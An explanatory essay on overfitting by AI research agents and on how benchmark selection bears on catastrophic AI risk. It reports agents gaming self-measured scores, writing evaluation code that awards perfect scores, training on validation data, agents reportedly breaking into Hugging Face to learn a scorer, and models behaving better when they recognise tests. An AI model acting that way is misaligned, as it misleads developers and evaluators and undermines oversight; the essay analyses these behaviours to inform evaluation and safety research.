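A simple example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2026. A person writes instructions in plain English. An agent then edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the score improved, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight, according to the blog techntrek (2026). The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text (lower is better). The agent may change the training file but not the data preparation or the scoring code.

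An agent does the same hill climbing that graduate students do, but faster. Its search is also more open-ended than Zoph and Le's architecture search, whose controller chose from a fixed set of settings, because the agent can try anything it can write as code. More elaborate search methods may add little. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 research tasks and found that a simple hill climber, which always builds on its best result so far, nearly matched the best agent that explored several branches.

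The agents' speed alone shouldn't cause much overfitting, because the gap between the luckiest model's score and its true performance grows slowly with the number of models tested. The greater danger is that an agent adapts each experiment to the earlier scores, as the majority-vote attacker does.

### Passing on a result in 32 tokens

Arora and Zhang argued that a model with a short description can't contain much information from the test set. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with agents, which are suitable because a fresh copy has no memory of earlier runs.

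An explorer agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, edited and trained models for up to several hundred rounds. After each round it received the model's score on validation examples that it couldn't open. Whenever a score set a new record, a second agent read the explorer's logs and summarised its strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, the reproducer, received this summary and the training data, but not the validation data, the explorer's code or its logs. It had to train the model described without doing any tuning. The reproducer passed if the explorer's validation result was no more than 5% better than its own, in relative terms.

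| Dataset | Task | Validation examples | Records reproduced from 32 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folktables | Predict from census data who earns over $50,000 | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Gene expression (synthetic) | Classify samples with 20,000 features | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a text is positive or negative | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify small images | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |
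| CIFAR-100 | Remove noise from images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
| ImageNet | Classify photos | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| HH-RLHF | Predict which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 | Predict text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |

The reproducers succeeded on 38 of 41 records, and did no better with the longer prompts. One prompt for SST-2 named a small published language model and gave its learning rate, batch size and a few other settings. On WikiText-103, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Its result was reproduced from a 16-token prompt but not from an 8-token one, which left out the batch size and other important settings.

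The 5% margin is generous, though. Reproducers that received no strategy averaged 91.1% on SST-2 and 79.2% on Folktables. The best models that agents found in a companion experiment reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so a reproducer with an empty prompt would have passed against those too. The gene data are better evidence that the prompts carried useful information, because reproducers without a strategy averaged 61.8% there, far below the 74.9% that an explorer reached.

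Bertran and colleagues also checked for overfitting more directly. They hid a third set of examples, the holdout, from every agent, and the explorers' scores on it stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets.

In the companion experiment, they used their one-bit version of the Ladder, which showed the explorer only whether its model had beaten the record. Over three runs per dataset, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The agents apparently made little use of the small score differences that the majority-vote attack depends on.

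### What the guarantees cover

The one-bit experiment comes with a guarantee for the explorer's own models on the five classification datasets. At 95% confidence, a refined calculation gives a margin of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and on how many records the explorer had already set. The validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points. At the explorers' final accuracies, chance would give that difference a standard deviation of at most half a point, so if the largest gap came late in a run, it may reflect mild overfitting.

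These margins hold only for searches of at most 50 submissions and seven records, limits that Bertran and colleagues fixed in advance. Autoresearch would reach 50 submissions in about four hours. With 5,000 validation examples, 500 submissions and 20 records, the basic version of their formula gives a margin of about 9 points for the last record, roughly twice the margin under the original limits.

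The guarantee for the prompt experiment is weaker and covers only the reproducer's model. If a prompt has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of V, the margin on n validation examples is

√(((B + 1) ln V + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call the formula loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real prompts use a narrow technical shorthand. A successful reproduction suggests that the explorer's model is sound too, but doesn't guarantee it.

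Both guarantees also assume that the agents learned about the validation examples only through the prompt or the one-bit answers. A language model may have seen public test sets such as CIFAR-10's in pre-training. Bertran and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain their results, because the explorers improved gradually and the shortest prompts failed. But they say they can't rule it out, and suggest using data collected after the model's training ended.

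An agent could inherit overfitting from published research without memorising any images. The validation and holdout images for CIFAR-10 are two halves of the standard evaluation set, and the language model has presumably read many papers by researchers who chose their methods by testing on those same images. Arora and Zhang's imaginary reader knew none of that research. Any overfitting the agent inherited would raise its score on both halves, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The synthetic gene data largely avoid this problem.

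### Agents with access to the validation data

Bertran and colleagues deliberately tried to cause overfitting to test whether their method could detect it. They gave explorers the validation examples and labels and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". On some datasets they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) and added wrong labels that a model could memorise to score higher.

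The agents trained on the validation data, either by fine-tuning their models on it at the end or by mixing it into the training set. In 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer on all 38, and on 6 of the other 64.

This case was easy to detect because the reproducers had no validation data to train on, so they could hardly have matched a score that came from training on it. The experiment doesn't show that the method would catch a one-point inflation, which can be enough to set a record. And if only one record in a hundred were badly overfitted, a false-alarm rate of 6 in 64 would produce about nine false alarms for every real case.

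The stress test is also weak evidence about adaptive overfitting, because the agents had the answers and didn't need to infer anything from scores. The instructions and the access changed together, so we can't tell how many agents would have trained on the validation data if only their access had changed.

### A less reassuring result from Kaggle contests

Agents work under harder conditions on MLE-bench, the collection of past Kaggle contests. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents on 22 of these contests for 24 hours at a time. Each agent estimated its models' quality by cross-validation on the training data and submitted the model with the best estimate. The researchers measured success by the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned a Kaggle medal.

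For an agent called AIDE, the medal rate implied by its own validation scores kept rising through the day, while the real rate on the test data levelled off and even fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues calculated that the medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if each agent had submitted whichever of its models scored best on the test data. Their best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts.

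They describe this as systematic overfitting, but part of the gain is luck, because the same test scores are used both to choose the model and to measure it. Medal rate also exaggerates small differences, because a tiny improvement can lift an entry over the threshold for a medal. A gain of 9 to 13 points in medal rate therefore doesn't mean that the validation scores were off by nearly that much.

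When Toledo and colleagues let agents use test scores throughout the search as well, the medal rate rose by 9.4 and 12.4 points for two agents that explored several branches, and by 15 and 16.6 points for two greedy ones. A greedy agent puts all its effort into whichever model looks best, so a misleading score can harm its results more. For the two exploring agents, a better final choice alone would have closed the whole gap, which suggests they had already found good models but failed to choose them. Submitting the top three models by validation score and counting the best of them raised the medal rate by about 10 points, though some of this gain is also luck.

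### Overfitting or a changing ruler?

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team, questioned the earlier explanation. In the earlier set-up, agents could use a different split of the data for each model, so a mediocre model could win because it happened to get an easy split.

A shared validation set reduces this noise because similar models often get the same examples right or wrong. Suppose two models are both 90% accurate, and on 4% of examples one is right and the other wrong. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.3 points if they are tested on separate sets of 1,000 examples, and 0.6 points if they are tested on the same set.

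The new system therefore splits the labelled data once and gives the agents 80% for training. It uses another 10% to score every model during the search and the last 10% only to choose the final model. The agents never see the labels for either 10%, and a separate program calculates the scores. The table shows the average position on the leaderboards of 30 Kaggle contests, where 100 is first place.

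| Set-up | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents measure their own results | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Agents start afresh instead of building on earlier models | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The agents kept improving for three days with the fixed evaluation, but made no progress after the first day when they measured their own results. The study describes the latter result as a decline, but the half-point fall between 24 and 72 hours is much smaller than the standard error of about four points.

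The best evidence against adaptive overfitting is that the system chose final models of about the same quality whether it used the 10% of examples that had guided the search or an untouched 10%. If the search had overfitted to the examples that guided it, using the untouched ones should have led to clearly better choices. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier trouble came from noisy evaluation, not from agents memorising the validation data. They add that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

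Noise and overfitting overlap as explanations here, though, because choosing a model that got a lucky split is selection on noise, like choosing the best of N equally good models. A fixed validation set reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. We also can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed, because the full system fixes the split, hides the labels and takes scoring away from the agents all at once.

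### Mistakes that raise the score

Taking the scoring away from agents matters because a search favors anything that raises the score, including a bug. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found evaluation code, written by an agent, that gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data. One such error can ruin the rest of a run, because no correctly scored model can beat a perfect score and the search keeps building on the model with the false one. They also report that agents gamed the results they measured themselves, which affects the search in the same way as an accidental error.

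Putting the scorer out of an agent's reach is a stronger defence than telling the agent to leave it alone. For this reason, Bertran and colleagues kept the validation files out of the agents' workspace and let the agents submit models only through a program that returned the score or the single bit. A separate scorer still needs good security. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

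### Improvements that fail under other conditions

Even with a sound scorer, a search can select changes that work only under the conditions of the search. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from an automated search in which AI agents modified a small language model to lower its validation bits per byte. The agents proposed a memory table that stores a learned set of numbers for each short sequence of tokens, to help the model predict the next token.

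The training and validation losses fell together during the first pass through the training text. When the text began to repeat, the training loss kept falling, but the validation loss stopped improving or rose. Switching off the tables removed this sudden split, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to rare sequences. The training text contains only a few of the words that could follow a rare sequence, and each repetition makes the model more confident that no other word will.

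This overfitting happens in the inner loop and doesn't come from reusing a test set. A new validation set of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem during the first pass, because the model predicted unseen text well at that point. The problem was much smaller with more training text. The problem matters most in later stages of training, when developers often repeat small, expensive datasets. When Yu and colleagues took a model with a small gap between its two losses and trained it further on repeated text, the gap grew again.

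Human researchers make this kind of mistake too, and memory tables like these were already in the research literature. But an agent can propose far more changes in a night than a person can retest with longer training, larger models or repeated data, which five-minute experiments leave out to save compute.

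## What follows for arguments about catastrophic risk from AI?

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI concern a model that pursues a harmful goal of its own. The outer loop suggests that harm could also occur without such a model. Developers choose models by scores that only partly reflect what people want. As the chosen models spread through the economy, the traits that raised their scores could cause damage that no model intended. The benchmark evidence makes the early steps of this argument plausible, but it is little help in judging whether the damage would be catastrophic.

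### Where the harmful optimization could come from

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) comes closest to this argument. Christiano observes that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals like helping that person decide which candidate would be good for society. He expects machine learning to widen this gap. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their failures. People would fix the measures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for human reasoning to correct.

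Christiano also describes a separate danger, in which a search over capable systems comes across some that seek influence. These would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. He says this could happen whether the search is done by gradient descent or by engineers' tweaking, but he doesn't know how often it would. This danger requires systems that pursue goals. Even his scenario about measurable goals involves "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals", so it only partly supports an argument based on developers' choices.

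Hubinger and colleagues use different terms. Their base optimizer is the process that produces a model, usually gradient descent, and its base objective is the criterion that process uses to score models. They call the match between this objective and the programmers' intentions outer alignment. Inner alignment, the main subject of their paper, is a further problem that arises only if the trained model is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the one used in training. Even if no model ever became an optimizer, developers could still be training and selecting for the wrong thing.

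Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) helps show what we can learn from benchmark studies. A selection process tries a candidate, gets feedback and tries another, and only the final choice matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one path to follow, so every decision counts. Demski notes that a single round of filtering has limited power, while repeated selection, as in evolution, has much more. A clever search is also partly a controller, because it has to choose what to test next.

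Benchmarking before release is mostly selection, since a laboratory can discard a model that fails. Once millions of people depend on a model, its developers face a control problem, because nobody can undo what the model has already done. Christiano's scenarios are mainly about that later stage. Studies of ImageNet or Kaggle can show whether selection worked as intended, but not whether a society could recover from a bad choice.

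### How much selection do benchmarks apply?

We can measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Meta reportedly tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, and choosing one of them provides at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8, bits of selection.

Bertran and colleagues' one-bit leaderboard for AI agents, with its limit of 50 submissions and seven records, conveys more. The first submission always sets a record, so the feedback from a run with seven records depends only on which of the other 49 submissions set the remaining six. There are 13,983,816 possibilities, or about 24 bits of information.

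Fifty exact scores on 5,000 examples could carry up to 50 × log₂ 5,001 ≈ 614 bits, but the agents gained nothing from the extra detail. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents often choose between very different strategies, whose effects are large enough to notice without precise scores.

Gradient training receives a much larger signal. Suppose a language model trains on a trillion tokens, and each supplies one bit that the model could not already predict. The total is a trillion bits, about 40 billion times as many as the one-bit leaderboard provides. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, can supply far fewer. If each attempt is marked only as a pass or a fail, it supplies at most one bit, though a million attempts can still supply a million bits. These are illustrative limits, since nobody knows how many of the bits affect any particular behaviour.

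The outer loop therefore can't put much detail into a model, but a trait can matter a lot even if selecting it takes only a few bits. If one candidate in 16 habitually flatters its users, four bits are enough to single it out. A developer who picks the best of 27 variants by users' votes could select that trait without noticing.

A few bits can also redirect the inner loop. Suppose a laboratory rewards one version of a model for experts' approval and another for users' approval, then keeps whichever method gives the higher leaderboard score. The choice conveys one bit, but it affects every later gradient update. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in evolution, which selects DNA and so shapes the brain only indirectly.

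The mild overfitting found on ImageNet and Kaggle gives only limited reassurance about catastrophic risk. Those studies suggest that researchers passed little information about particular test examples into their models, but selecting for a simple harmful trait takes much less information. Such a trait could also raise scores on a new test of the same kind, in which case that test would not expose it.

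### Choosing with a detector or training against it

Developers can also use the outer loop to make models safer by testing each one for misalignment (a tendency to act against the developers' intentions) and rejecting those that fail. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that this is much safer than training a model to pass the test.

In his example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who keeps trying new ideas until a model passes therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time.

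MacDermott also assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's parameters would make it pass. Gradient descent would probably find that change, so nearly all the models would pass and only about 10% would be aligned. He admits this isn't a mathematical certainty, because nobody knows exactly what path training would take.

In general, if a share b of models is aligned, and aligned and misaligned models pass with probabilities p and q, the chance that a passing model is aligned is

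bp / (bp + (1 − b)q).

| Share of models aligned | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% |

The top row is MacDermott's example. The last row uses the odds he gives for a pessimistic case, in which aligned models are rare and only twice as likely to pass. The second row shows what might happen if developers learned from earlier results and unintentionally proposed models that were better at passing. MacDermott concedes that real validation works partly like this, but thinks it is still much closer to random retries than to gradient descent. The experiments by Bertran and colleagues fit his view, since their agents overfitted badly only when they could train on the validation data.

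Retrying does no harm in his example because each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. A reader objected that ideas probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one, even if no idea works. The chance that this model is aligned is only 35%. If the first ten attempts failed and the eleventh passed, the chance falls to 19%. Anyone judging the final model therefore needs to know how many earlier ones failed, just as a reader of a leaderboard needs to know how many variants a company tested.

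Training against a detector isn't always worse. Another reader pointed out that training changes the share of aligned models as well as the pass rates. If it raised the aligned share to 50% and the pass rate of misaligned models to 50%, a passing model would be aligned 64% of the time. MacDermott's conclusion depends on his assumption that misaligned models can easily learn to pass. That is plausible for a weak detector but needs testing for each detector. A developer who trains against some detectors could still keep others out of the search entirely, as a test set is supposed to be.

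### Safety scores that rise with capability

A detector is useful only if it measures safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability instead. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, which captured 71% of the variation in those results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means a safer model.

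| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 62% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Little social bias | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text games | −50% |
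| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP | Little knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81% to −88% |

A typical capability benchmark would correlate at roughly 84% with a summary that captures 71% of the variation. So ETHICS and TruthfulQA rank models about as a capability test would, while Chatbot Arena's ranking differs more. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely track capability. They warn that companies can present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

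The negative correlations matter more for the argument about selection. If the same correlations held among a company's 27 variants, choosing the most capable would raise the expected ETHICS score by about 1.6 standard deviations and lower the sycophancy score by about 1.3. They may not hold there, because the 26 models are old and ranged from very small to fairly large, while variants of one model differ much less. If they do, a developer could report better ethics scores while choosing a model that flatters its users more.

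A benchmark can be useful even when the correlation is high. People are better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the reason. The problem is treating the score as evidence of separate work on safety. A better measure sometimes solves this. The Brier score is a common measure of how well a model's stated confidence matches reality, but it also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

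### Models that recognise tests

A safety test can also mislead if models behave differently when they recognise it. An ImageNet image is the same whether or not a classifier is being scored on it, but a language model's instructions can contain signs of a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether conversations came from tests (413 conversations) or from real use (333). The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

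This experiment measures what models can recognise when asked. It doesn't show whether they think about tests unprompted, or act differently if they do. The result also depends on where the conversations came from, because conversations with Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

Some evidence suggests that models do behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues relay Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn says that when researchers suppressed that model's internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, it mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute,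 which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

However, a study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. Such remarks are also rare in some settings. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models made them less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it.

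*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it, which makes these findings easier to reconcile. A model might do one without the next. The size of the effect probably varies between models and tasks, and nobody has shown that it is large everywhere. But it has already affected at least one safety assessment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

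Selecting models with a test can be dangerous because the test can't separate models that always behave well from models that behave well only when they recognise a test. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates always behave well, another 10 do so only in recognisable tests, and 80 misbehave even there. A test that records behaviour perfectly will pass 20 models, and half of them will misbehave outside recognisable tests. Running the test again, or adding more questions of the same kind, won't improve those odds. Picking a model that passes takes only about 2.3 bits of selection, since one in five does. A model doesn't need a hidden plan to behave differently in tests. It might have learned in training that prompts of a certain style call for cautious answers.

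Developers could reject models that mention tests, but this might favour models that recognise tests without saying so. Looking inside a model is more promising. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to do this. Li and colleagues recommend reporting each safety test's results together with how easily models can recognise the test, which does not require such access.

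### Two ways to read the mild overfitting

An optimist can point out that the field often catches its own mistakes. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set, relabelled its images and withdrew faulty coding benchmarks. Most of the methods that won on the old image tests also kept their advantage on new ones. If developers correct safety tests in the same way, bad proxies may not last long enough to do great harm.

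This is evidence against the view that people who optimize a score soon stop paying attention to anything else. But Christiano also expects corrections to work at first, so success today doesn't count strongly against his prediction. That is also a weakness in his argument, because a prediction of early success and later failure is hard to test before the failure arrives. The corrections so far also depended on people being able to check the answers. People could see from a photo that its label was wrong, but nobody can tell from a model's answers how it will behave in situations that no test has covered.

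A pessimist can accept that benchmark gains are mostly genuine and worry for that reason. If the outer loop selects for real capability, it will also tend to produce models that know more about building weapons, as the WMDP results suggest. Ren and colleagues make the related point that greater capability can improve truthfulness while increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse. On this view, severe overfitting would have been safer, because the models would have been weaker than their scores implied. However, WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the harm that knowledge does depends on who can use the model, which requests it refuses and what else an attacker would need.
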